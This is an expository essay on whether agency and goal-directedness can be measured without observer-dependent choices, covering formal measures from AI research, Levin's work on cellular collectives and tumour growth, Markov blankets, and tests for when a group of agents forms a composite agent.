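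How much the objection matters depends on what an account of agency is for. Dung says that his account can be read either as a theory of what agency really is or as a useful way of comparing systems. A biologist can compare the capacities of a cat and a larva without deciding whether the differences are differences in agency. But someone who wants to know what agency really is has to decide this, and can't do so just by showing that a capacity varies among agents.

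## Whether a degree of agency can be measured without the observer's choices

Dung's profiles depend on judgement. Someone has to decide that a bacterium's goal-directedness is minimal and a person's is high, and someone else might decide differently. Several computer scientists have tried to replace such judgements with a calculation that starts from what a system does. If the calculation needed no prior choices, two people observing the same system would get the same figure.

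### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea of the intentional stance into a contest between two kinds of explanation. We describe a device by a rule that fixes how it responds to each input. We describe an agent by a goal, and predict that it will mostly do whatever best achieves that goal. The observer lists the possible devices and the possible agents, gives each a starting weight, and works out how probable the observed behaviour would be if each were the true explanation. The weighted average over the agents is the likelihood of the behaviour if the system is an agent, and the average over the devices is its likelihood if the system is a device. If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally probable, Bayes' rule gives:

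P(agent, given the behaviour) = agent likelihood / (agent likelihood + device likelihood)

Suppose a toy car drives around a room, and its route has a likelihood of 0.02 if the car is an agent and 0.005 if it is a device. An observer who initially thought the two equally probable would now give the car a probability of 0.02 / 0.025, or 0.8, of being an agent. An observer who initially thought devices four times as probable as agents would get only 0.5 from the same route.

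The probability of 0.8 is how likely the car is to be an agent, not its degree of agency. If the car made a second, independent trip with the same two likelihoods, the probability would rise to 0.94, but the car would be no more of an agent. Similarly, a paternity test can make it more probable that a man is a father without making him more of a father.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices reacted only to the square in front of them and their own last move. The possible agents headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The probability that the triangle was an agent was about four in a billion when it ran in circles for 25 steps, and about 0.999 when it went straight to the magenta balloon. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away still counted as an agent,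 because a device would have been unlikely to get there at all.

Another route shows how much the observer's assumptions matter. The triangle seemed to be heading for the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. If the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, this route was about a trillion times more probable for a device than for an agent. Allowing for occasional changes of goal made it hundreds of trillions of times more probable for an agent than for a device.

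The result also depends on the list of devices. If the list includes every possible computer program, it includes programs that take a goal and work out how to achieve it. The device explanation can then be worse than the agent explanation by only a limited amount, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues accept that their answer is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge. They say the thermostat is on a "knife edge", because "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

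### Changing the world and watching for a response

A system can accidentally do exactly what a goal requires. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it isn't trying to. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that we can tell the difference by asking what would happen if the pipe were wider. The rock would stay the same, whereas a plumber who knew about the change would fetch a bigger rock. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently.

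They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left with a probability of 10%. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time:

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7

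If the mouse tries to go left, it gets the cheese only 30% of the time. An experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, its policy depends on where the cheese tends to be. The experimenter can also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the opposite way from where it aims, and see whether it starts aiming away from the cheese.

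A further experiment can reveal the mouse's goal. The experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The method can therefore identify a goal as well as an agent, if the mouse notices the changes and responds to them in the best way.

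By this test, a thermostat on its own is not an agent. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But if its designers had known it would control a cooler, they would probably have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

The test gives a yes or no, so it doesn't measure a degree of agency. Kenton and colleagues say that its answer also depends on which variables the observer chooses to include in the model before looking for agents. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, for example, the method treats the mouse's position as something the mouse wants for its own sake. Describing the same system in coarser terms may also change whether the method finds an agent.

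### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that comes in degrees, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. A system's score for a goal depends on how much better we can predict its actions by assuming that it pursues the goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

The calculation starts with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it satisfies the supposed goal. For every average level of success that the system could achieve, we find the most random way of behaving that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does. We then pick the level of success whose model best predicts what the system actually does. For a single decision, the score is:

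score = average of [log P(action, on the best model) − log P(action, if chosen at random)]

If there are several decisions, we add up their scores.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives this a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the average log probability under that model is (0.8 × log 0.8) + (0.2 × log 0.2), or about −0.50. Random choice gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that goes each way half the time scores 0. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because avoiding the cheese that often by chance is as unlikely as reaching it that often.

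In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent on a 4-by-10 grid that had to reach a goal without going over a cliff, while a wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and, at each size, calculated the best policy's score for the goal it had been given. The score was 37.8 with one square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 with two, three and four. A larger goal is generally easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to.

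They also calculated a score without specifying the goal, by searching for whichever utility function best predicted the behaviour. With four goal squares, this raised the score for the same policy from 18.9 to about 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those. Its score therefore depends on whether we measure how well it pursues the goal it was given or any goal at all.

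The score also depends heavily on which variables the goal can refer to. If the goal can be about the actions themselves, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because we can say that its goal is to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions and the number of options. A mouse choosing among four directions can score 1.39 on a single move, twice the maximum for a mouse choosing between two, even if both want the cheese equally.

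MacDermott and colleagues present their measure as an improvement on the test in *Discovering Agents*, which two of them also worked on. The earlier test requires the observer to label some variables as mechanisms, which determine how other variables behave, as the slipperiness of the ice does. The same mouse can be modelled with or without these labels, and the test detects an agent only when the model includes them. The newer measure doesn't need the labels, but the observer still has to choose the variables.

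### Four choices about a thermostat

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can measure any system's agency without first choosing a frame. They start from the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, but split its norm into having a goal and adapting behaviour to pursue it. An agent must then have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal and adapt. They claim that each condition requires a choice by the observer. Their thermostat example can be extended to all four.

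One choice is where to draw the system's boundary. For a thermostat, the system could be the box on the wall, the box and the heater, or the box and the engineers who designed it. This choice affects the result of Kenton's test, which the box fails on its own but passes with its designers. However, this need not make agency relative, because each boundary defines a different thing to measure, just as a woman with her suitcase is a different thing to weigh than the woman alone. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument doesn't depend on the boundary alone. Barandiaran and colleagues would add that a living cell makes its own boundary, which a thermostat doesn't.

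The observer must also choose which variables to consider when deciding whether the thermostat is the source of its actions. If we consider only the temperature of the room and the position of the switch, the cold seems to turn the switch on. When we add the target temperature and the circuit that compares it with the room's temperature, something inside the thermostat seems to be in control. Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton's finding that the choice of variables can determine whether a model contains an agent.

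The goal is harder still because we can invent one for anything, as with the lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is. Suppose the thermostat gets the same reward, say zero, whatever happens. Switching the heater on, switching it off and never doing anything again are then equally good. A constant reward therefore fits any behaviour, so we can't tell from the thermostat's behaviour alone whether it has this empty goal or a real one.

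To rule out the empty goal, we need a further principle, such as preferring goals that help us predict. MacDermott's measure rules it out because, when every action is equally good, the most random behaviour is random choice, which predicts nothing better than chance and so scores zero. Abel and colleagues count relying on such a principle as part of choosing a frame. They are right that it is a choice, but there is a good reason for it, since a goal that fits everything a thermostat could do gives us no idea what it will do next.

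Finally, the observer must decide what counts as adapting. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room gets cold and off when it warms up. It adapts if any response to a change counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule, because it follows the same rule all winter. This choice also affects what we should expect, since only a thermostat that could change its rule might learn that the family is away at weekends.

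Abel and colleagues call their argument "purely philosophical". They give no formal proof and leave a precise definition of a frame for later work. Some of their supporting claims are also weaker than their conclusion. On the source of action, for instance, they claim only that in some cases two plausible choices of variables give different answers. This shows that some judgements of agency vary with the frame, but a healthy adult might count as an agent under every plausible choice of variables.

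### Missing cheese and a second mouse

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Much of its case consists of variations on MacDermott's mouse example.

In one variation, there is no cheese, so no route is better than any other for getting it, and a mouse searching for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the definition is too permissive because every way of behaving counts as equally good. MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this by proving that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this may also deal with a stone that is said to want cheese but can't move. But they point out that zero is the highest possible score when there is no cheese, so a low score doesn't show that the mouse has no interest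 in it.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. A mouse that wanted to reach the black hole would again look no different from one moving at random. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the proof helps here depends on how we model the case and what we mean by affecting the goal. If both routes are equally good, the score is zero by definition, though the mouse may still want something, as with the missing cheese.

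They use a third case to argue that the measure may be impossible to compute in practice. Two mice smell the same cheese and choose where to go at the same time, each taking the other's choice into account. MacDermott's models can't represent this because they don't allow causes to run in a circle. Game theory offers ways around the problem, but they require assumptions about whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

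The need to assume cooperation or competition supports the claim that the observer's choices matter, though the difficulty of the calculation doesn't. Nobody can work out the best opening move in chess, but that doesn't make the answer depend on the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

Their more general objection is that goals can be more or less specific. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. If there is only one piece of cheese in the maze, all three goals would lead to the same behaviour. An experimenter could learn more by swapping the cheese for a different kind or for a peanut, following Kenton's approach. But each experiment rules out only some of the possible goals, and the experimenter has to decide which distinctions are worth testing.

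Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals have no distinctive signature inside a system, because many different arrangements can serve the same goal. But they admit that the programs might have been unsuited to the job, and the result concerns only simple networks and two artificial tasks.

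### Is agency like velocity?

Velocity also depends on a frame, but nobody thinks that it is in the eye of the beholder. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 5 km/h while the train travels at 100 km/h. She is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Neither figure is her real velocity, but both are correct, and a simple rule connects them:

velocity relative to the ground = velocity relative to the train + velocity of the train

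Near the speed of light, the rule is more complicated but just as exact. Someone on the platform who knows the train's speed can therefore use a measurement made on board without measuring the passenger again.

A measure of agency, like a velocity, is relative to a frame but not arbitrary. It is incomplete until we say which options and goal we attributed to the mouse and how we scored it. Once we have made those choices, anyone who correctly calculates the score for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time will get 0.19.

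The choice of frame need not be arbitrary either, although Abel and colleagues call it that. Someone who wants to know what will happen when the heater is replaced has good reason to draw the boundary around the thermostat alone. Someone who wants to know why it turns the heat on in cold weather has good reason to include its designers. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain.

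It is less clear that agency has a rule like the one for the train. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same if we multiply all the utilities by the same number (other than zero) or add the same amount to each, so it doesn't matter whether the cheese is worth 1 or 100. But this is more like converting kilometres into miles than stepping off the train, because the supposed goal hasn't changed.

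Another of their results comes closer. Suppose the mouse's actions today affect what happens next week only through where it is tomorrow. Then its score for goals about tomorrow's position must be at least as high as its score for goals about next week. This connects the scores for two choices of variables, but it sets only a minimum. If the score for next week is 0.3, the score for tomorrow could be 0.3 or much higher, and we would have to examine the mouse's behaviour again to find out.

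Other changes of frame don't have even this kind of limit. By Kenton's test, a thermostat alone is not an agent, but we can't infer from this whether the thermostat and its designers together are. Similarly, knowing how probable the triangle's route is for an agent with a fixed goal isn't enough to work out how probable it is for one that changes goals. We have to start again from the route itself. Kenton and colleagues mostly leave moving between sets of variables to future work, and Abel and colleagues offer no conversion rules.

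A property can be real even if knowing its value under one choice doesn't tell us its value under another. Whether a bird is common depends on the region, and knowing that it is common in France doesn't tell us whether it is common in Spain. But there is a fact about whether it is common in each country, and a birdwatcher can get it wrong. Agency may be similar. We could then compare a cat with a thermostat if we scored them both in the same way, but a score of 3 for the cat on one choice of variables and 2 for the thermostat on another wouldn't show that the cat had more agency.

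Some judgements might hold in every reasonable frame, just as every observer gets the same value for the speed of light in a vacuum. A rock wedged in a pipe behaves the same however the world changes, so it fails any standard of adaptation. People respond to changes and also revise the rules by which they respond, so they meet even the stricter standard, which requires both. The observer's choice of standard matters most for systems like the thermostat, which responds to changes but doesn't revise its rules, and so passes one standard and fails the other. If the cat ranked above the thermostat in every reasonable frame, we could say that it had more agency without naming a frame, though we would still need a way to decide which frames are reasonable.

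## The view that living things are agents made of agents

A cat is made of cells, and each cell takes in food, repairs itself and responds to its neighbours. If a bacterium can be an agent, as Barandiaran and colleagues hold, it would be strange if living inside a cat stopped a cell from being one. If the cells and the cat are all agents, the cat is a composite agent, an agent with other agents among its parts.

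The biologist Michael Levin (2022) writes in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* that "all known cognitive agents are collective intelligences", because we are all made of parts. Having parts is not enough to make something a collective of agents, since a clock has parts and nobody thinks its gears are agents. But Levin adds that the parts of living things are themselves agents in important ways. On his view there are agents at every level, from the networks of molecules inside a cell to cells, organs, animals and swarms.

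Levin thinks agency comes in degrees, and that we find out how much a system has by experimenting on it. He ranks systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. We have to rebuild a clock's works to change what it does, but we only have to change the setting on a thermostat. We can train a dog with rewards and give a person reasons. The test is close to Dennett's, because the right way to treat a system is the one that gives us the most prediction and control for the least effort. For example, people have taught pigeons to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts without knowing what any of the birds' neurons were doing. Levin accepts that these judgements depend on the observer, so the problems about frames apply to his agents too.

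He applies the same test to things that few people would think of training. In computer models, networks of genes that switch one another on and off can learn to associate one stimulus with another, much as Pavlov's dogs associated a bell with food. If the networks in living cells can do this, doctors might be able to train them with timed doses of a drug instead of altering the genes.

### What cells do together

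The best evidence for agents above the level of the cell comes from how bodies build and repair themselves. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) describes tadpoles that experimenters altered so that their eyes, jaws and other facial organs grew in the wrong places. The organs moved along paths they don't normally take, and stopped when they had formed a largely normal frog face. A tail grafted onto a salamander's side slowly turns into a limb. A tube in a developing kidney is normally about ten cells around, but when experimenters make the cells much larger, a single cell can bend around on itself to form a tube of the same width.

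These groups of cells meet Dung's standard for goal-directedness because they reach the same state from different starting points and by different means. No single cell has a face or a limb, so Levin attributes the goal to the group.

He also thinks that groups of cells make decisions. The cells on the left and right of an early embryo normally switch on different genes. When experimenters disrupt the signals that control this, each side may take on the left or the right identity at random, but all the cells on a side take on the same one.

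This is weaker evidence than the tadpoles' faces, because neighbours can come to match just by copying one another, and copying alone wouldn't put a misplaced eye back where it belongs. Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015), in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, simulated an embryo as a grid of 100 squares with random electrical states and a bias that favoured one state on the left and the opposite state on the right. Each square repeatedly shifted its state towards that of its four nearest neighbours. In most runs, the grid settled into two large uniform regions in under 50 rounds. The simulation was about voltage rather than genes, but it shows that large regions of a tissue can reach a uniform state even when each part responds only to its immediate surroundings.

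### The cognitive light cone

Levin borrows the idea of a light cone from physics to compare agents. An event's light cone contains everything that could affect it, or that it could affect, without anything travelling faster than light. A system's cognitive light cone covers the events it can measure, model and try to affect. It extends outwards in space, back in time as far as the system remembers and forward as far as it anticipates. A system with a larger cone can have larger goals.

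| System | Reach in space | Reach in time | Example of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cell | Itself and its immediate surroundings | Short: a swimming bacterium compares conditions now with conditions just before | Finding food |
| Tissue | A whole organ or limb | Up to a century of upkeep in a human body | Regrowing a limb to the right size |
| Dog | Less than several miles | Long memory, but looks ahead less than two weeks | Getting a reward |
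| Human | Sometimes the whole planet or beyond | About a century back and decades ahead | Travelling to other stars |

Levin's cones can overlap. A dog, its liver and one of its liver cells each have their own cone, and the three can cooperate or compete. He adds that a part remains a separate self only to the extent that it limits the information it receives from its neighbours. If every cell in a tissue shared all its information with the others, nothing would distinguish one cell's state from the tissue's.

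The entries for dogs and humans are Levin's illustrations rather than measurements, and he calls the scheme only semi-quantitative. The entry for tissue raises a more serious problem, because the light cone combines how long a system keeps pursuing a goal with how far ahead it looks. A thermostat can keep a house warm for thirty years by responding only to the current temperature. A tissue might likewise keep a limb in order for decades by repairing damage when it occurs. Someone saving for retirement, by contrast, is thinking now about a date thirty years away. A human tissue may pursue a goal for longer than a dog does, but there is little reason to think that it looks further ahead.

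### Tumour-like growths in tadpoles

Levin uses the light cone to explain cancer. Healthy cells exchange signals through gap junctions, tiny channels that connect the insides of neighbouring cells. He thinks these signals enable a cell to help maintain an organ. A cell that loses them treats the rest of the body as its surroundings and goes back to multiplying and moving to wherever conditions are best, as its single-celled ancestors did. Its goals shrink in size from an organ to a single cell, and in time from decades to perhaps a year, since the tumour may kill the body it feeds on. On this reading, a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one, but has a smaller self to serve.

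The experiments behind this interpretation change the voltage across cell membranes. The inside of a cell is normally negative compared with the outside, and cancer cells tend to be less negative than healthy ones. Desoyer, Šupe and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer*, a review of research since 2010, give the example of human liver cancer stem cells, which measured about −7 millivolts, while the comparison cells measured −23. They conclude that the change in voltage is partly an effect of cancer and, in some settings, also a cause.

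Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, tested whether it was a cause. They injected one cell of each 16-cell African clawed frog embryo with instructions for making two proteins. The first was a mutant form of the human protein KRAS, which causes tumour-like growths. The second responded to light by moving positive charge out of the cell, which made the inside more negative. Starting four hours after the injection, they shone light on some of the embryos for 24 hours and kept the rest unlit as controls.

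The light reduced the number of embryos that developed growths by 32%. When the experimenters used a different light-sensitive protein, which lets charge leak out instead of pumping it out, the reduction was 31%. Two such different proteins had almost the same effect, which suggests that the effect came from the voltage. In another test, the experimenters waited until the growths had formed before turning on the light, and 31% more embryos lost their growths than in the unlit group.

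So voltage affects whether cells given instructions for a cancer-causing protein form a growth, and whether the growth lasts. We can accept this without thinking that the cells have goals. Desoyer and colleagues cite evidence that making a cell's voltage more negative can stop it from copying its DNA and dividing, which might be all that happened in the tadpoles.

Another experiment from Levin's laboratory shows that distant parts of the body affect a growth. Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, made the voltage of cells far from the site of the cancer-causing protein more negative, and growths became roughly 30 to 40% less common. They propose a chemical explanation, although the effect seems at first to favour Levin's reading. They suggest that the change in voltage affects where certain bacteria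 gather, and that these bacteria make butyrate, which slows the division of tumour cells. An antibiotic that kills such bacteria made growths 32% more common. Chernet and Levin had no way to track butyrate inside a living tadpole, so the explanation is tentative. If it is right, talk of shrunken goals is unnecessary unless it predicts something that the chemical explanation doesn't.

Levin uses this view to predict that interfering with communication between cells can trigger cancer and that restoring communication can suppress it. Some evidence supports him. For example, mice that lack one of the proteins that form gap junctions develop liver tumours 25 times as often as usual. But in their 2015 paper, Chernet and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in tadpoles. They injected a dye small enough to pass through gap junctions, and it spread from the growth into the surrounding tissue in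 all five embryos tested, so the growths were still connected to the body. Blocking gap junctions on the same side of the embryo as the cancer-causing protein reduced the share of embryos with growths from 35% to about 28%. Blocking them only on the opposite side reduced it to roughly 19%. Adding extra-permeable junctions to the rest of the body made growths more common.

If the growths formed because cells lost communication with the body, cutting more connections should have produced more growths. Levin could reply that the pattern of communication matters rather than the amount, and the 2015 paper suggests something like this. But then he needs to say which patterns shrink a cell's goals. Otherwise, his reading would fit the results whether blocking gap junctions caused growths or prevented them.

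### Markov blankets

Another way to find agents within agents is to look for boundaries instead of goals. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings, and a Markov blanket, an idea that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, gives a statistical version of this. A set of variables is a blanket between the inside and the outside of a system if:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

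The vertical line means "given". Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside, and vice versa.

The simplest case is a chain of three variables. Suppose that sugar outside a bacterium tends to switch on a sensor in its membrane, and that the sensor tends to make the bacterium produce an enzyme for digesting sugar:

sugar → sensor → enzyme

There is sugar half the time. The sensor is on 80% of the time when there is sugar and 20% of the time when there isn't. The bacterium makes the enzyme 90% of the time when the sensor is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Sugar and enzyme then occur together 37% of the time. If they were unrelated, it would be only 25%, so someone who knew about the sugar could make a better guess about the enzyme. But suppose we already know that the sensor is on:

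p(sugar | sensor on) = 0.8

p(enzyme | sensor on) = 0.9

p(sugar and enzyme | sensor on) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

When the sensor is on, the enzyme is 90% likely whether or not there is sugar. Sugar also makes no difference to the enzyme's probability when the sensor is off, so the sensor is a blanket between the sugar and the enzyme.

A real cell also affects its surroundings. *Multiscale integration* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2019) therefore divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In a cell, the sensory states belong to the surface of the membrane and the active states to the filaments that move it.

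The inside and outside may become independent only once we know the sensor's whole history, not just its present state. For example, if the sensor switched off a second ago, there may still be some sugar outside and some enzyme inside, and each is a clue to the other.

A blanket alone doesn't give a system goals. Ramstead and colleagues get these from the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that a living thing acts to avoid states that would be surprising for its kind. A human body is usually at about 36.5 °C, so a much lower temperature would be surprising in this sense. When someone gets cold, they respond at different scales. Skin cells raise the hairs, the nervous system starts the muscles shivering, and the person puts on a coat.

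### From cells to tissues

Ramstead and colleagues hold that blankets exist at every scale, around cells, organs, whole animals, and even animals together with the surroundings they have adapted to. The blankets at one scale can form a blanket at the next because a cell affects other cells only through its boundary. If we know what the boundary does, we can work out what happens to the cell's neighbours without considering its interior, so we can describe a tissue using only the boundaries of its cells and look for a larger blanket among them.

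Imagine five cells in a row, with fluid at both ends, where each cell affects only whatever is next to it:

fluid – 1 – 2 – 3 – 4 – 5 – fluid

The fluid can affect cells 2, 3 and 4 only through cells 1 and 5. Once we know everything that cells 1 and 5 have done, we can learn nothing more about the middle three from the fluid. Cells 1 and 5 are therefore a blanket, and the row has an inside and a boundary, as each of its cells does. We could then treat the row as one unit, put it beside other rows, and look for a blanket around an organ.

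The larger blanket doesn't remove the smaller ones. Ramstead and colleagues conclude that the boundaries of a living system are "nested and multiple", and that what we want to explain determines which matters most. We might look at the whole body to explain shivering, but at a few skin cells to explain why one hair stands up.

### Blankets are easy to find

But in the same row, cells 1 and 4 are a blanket around cells 2 and 3, and cells 2 and 4 are a blanket around cell 3. Any stretch of cells has a blanket, which is whatever lies on either side of it. Nobody would call every such stretch a tissue, let alone an agent.

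Every variable in a network of causes and effects has a Markov blanket, which consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In a textbook example, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm may lead a neighbour to phone. The blanket of the burglary consists of the alarm and the earthquake. The earthquake is not part of the burglar's boundary, but it belongs to the blanket because, once we know that the alarm has gone off, hearing about an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

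Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) develop this objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They distinguish two things that people call "Markov blankets". A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a statistical model, and identifies which variables we can ignore when making an inference. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and the world. Finding a Pearl blanket doesn't show that there is a Friston blanket in the same place. To infer that there is one, we need further assumptions about what sorts of things exist, which the mathematics doesn't provide.

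Defenders' best answer is that an organism makes its own boundary. Ramstead and colleagues had already argued that a cell's blanket is "an achievement", which the cell must maintain through its own activity or dissolve into its surroundings. The cells in the middle of the row do nothing to maintain a boundary around cells 2 and 3 in particular, so that blanket is only a fact about our model.

This is a good reason to treat a membrane differently from an earthquake. But then self-maintenance distinguishes the cell, which was already part of the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, and the blanket only describes the result. Ramstead has since become more cautious. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, say that a blanket "merely indicates a possible partitioning" of a system into two interacting parts.

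### Blankets that move

Most earlier work assumed that a blanket always consists of the same components. This assumption poorly fits living things, which constantly exchange matter with their surroundings, and a flame travelling along a fuse, which consists of different material from one second to the next. Beck and Ramstead designed an algorithm that can follow such a boundary as it moves.

The algorithm starts with observations of many small elements over time, such as the points along a fuse. It labels each element as part of an object's inside, part of its boundary or part of the environment, and it can change the label later. It also looks for simple laws that describe how the inside, the boundary and the environment affect one another. It alternates between using the labels to find the laws and using the laws to improve the labels. It favours whichever division makes the behaviour of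 the whole system simplest to describe.

This partly answers the complaint that blankets are everywhere, because most of them would not make anything simpler. Beck and Ramstead report that the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a simulated cell, but also those of a burning fuse and of Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a row of hanging steel balls knock against one another. The algorithm therefore finds objects, only some of which are agents. It also still depends to some extent on the observer's judgement, because Beck and Ramstead want its divisions to largely agree with human intuition.

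Their way of classifying objects creates a further difficulty for counting agents. They treat two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave in the same way, whatever is going on inside. Suppose two robots move and respond identically, but one has a single controller and the other has a hundred small controllers that bargain with one another. By this standard, the robots are the same type. We would have to look inside each robot for further blankets to find out whether it contains other agents.

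### Predicting one's own future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, don't require a physical boundary at all. They propose that an individual is something that carries information from its past into its future. The more a system's present state tells us about its next state, the more of an individual it is:

self-prediction = uncertainty about the next state − uncertainty that remains once we know the present state

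Suppose a gene is on half the time, and each day has a 90% chance of staying as it was the day before. If we don't know today's state, our uncertainty about tomorrow's is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. Knowing today's state reduces this to about 0.47 bits. The self-prediction is the difference, about 0.53 bits. It would be a full bit if the gene never changed, and zero if its state were random each day.

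A high score can be misleading because a system may only be following its surroundings. For example, a puddle might be frozen whenever the previous day was cold. If the weather has a 90% chance of staying the same from one day to the next, the puddle also scores 0.53 bits. But today's weather already determines whether the puddle will be frozen tomorrow, so knowing the puddle's present state doesn't improve the prediction. Krakauer and colleagues therefore also measure how much a system's past helps predict its future once the state of its environment is known. They distinguish organismal, colonial and driven individuals, which differ in how much they depend on their environment and how much they inherit from their own past.

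On this account, something can be partly an individual, because scores come in degrees. Individuals can also contain other individuals, because we can score both a whole and its parts. In a swarm of bees, the number of scouts at each hollow tree an hour ago may be a good guide to the number there now, even if different scouts have taken over. Each bee would still have her own score, but the swarm would then carry forward information that no single bee carries, even though the scouts are spread over several miles and have no membrane around them.

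Like the measures of agency, the scores depend on the observer's choices, including how far ahead to predict. A bee's position may be easy to predict a second ahead but impossible a day ahead. A high score also wouldn't make something an agent. A boulder isn't trying to keep its shape, even though its shape today predicts its shape tomorrow very well, whatever the weather.

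## Tests of when several agents make up one

Something can be a unit without being an agent. A boulder's present state predicts its future well, and a burning fuse has a boundary, but neither is an agent. Groups add a further difficulty, because every member may have a goal while the group has none. A football team seems to want to win, but a crowd of shoppers in a mall doesn't seem to want anything, even though each shopper does.

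In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit says he has no satisfactory account of what distinguishes a group that is an agent from one that isn't. For now he uses Dennett's test of whether it makes sense to treat the group as having beliefs and desires. He calls for a mathematical theory of agents made of agents, with three requirements. The whole and its parts must be the same type of thing, which rules out a theory in which agents vote and produce a contract. The theory must be rich enough to describe real situations, including those in which the whole gains agency at its parts' expense. It must also represent aims, not just actions. Kulveit adds that the whole need not be more powerful than its parts, as with a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which may have some agency but not much.

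Three proposals are meant to make the test for a composite agent more exact. The first tests whether the members do better because they are organised, the second whether we can predict the group as if it were one agent, and the third whether every member gains from belonging.

### Getting out of a rut together

A ball rolling down a hillside stops in the first hollow it reaches, even if a much deeper valley lies over the next ridge. The hollow is a local minimum, meaning that every small move from it leads upwards. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, starts from this example because nobody thinks the ball is an agent.

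Groups can get stuck in the same way. Suppose Ana and Ben meet at a pub, the Swan, every Friday. Each gets 1 unit of enjoyment if both are at the Swan, 2 if both are at the Crown, and 0 if they are in different pubs. Both would prefer the Crown, but whoever went there first would spend the evening alone, so neither moves.

If they switched one after the other, their total enjoyment would go from 2 to 0 and then to 4. Watson calls this delayed gratification, and treats it as the mark of goal-directed behaviour if the system goes uphill in a direction that leads somewhere better. Randomly shaking the hillside might also get the ball out of its hollow, but that wouldn't show that the ball had any information about where the valley was.

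A ball with momentum can roll over a small bump, and it will tend to end up lower if the slope behind it is a good guide to the slope ahead. Watson thinks this is barely agency, because momentum stores only one direction and loses even that when the ball turns. Agency in this sense is a matter of degree, and a system with detailed knowledge of the landscape would have more of it, because it could climb a long way towards a particular valley.

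To apply the idea to a group, Watson compares how well the parts do as they are now organised with how well the same parts would do without that organisation:

gain from organisation = parts' total satisfaction when organised − their total satisfaction when unorganised

If Ana and Ben come to trust each other enough to switch pubs, the gain is 4 − 2 = 2. The pair then has more agency than its members, because its organisation gets them more of what they already wanted. The test gives a degree of agency, and we don't have to decide beforehand whether the parts or the whole are agents in any absolute sense.

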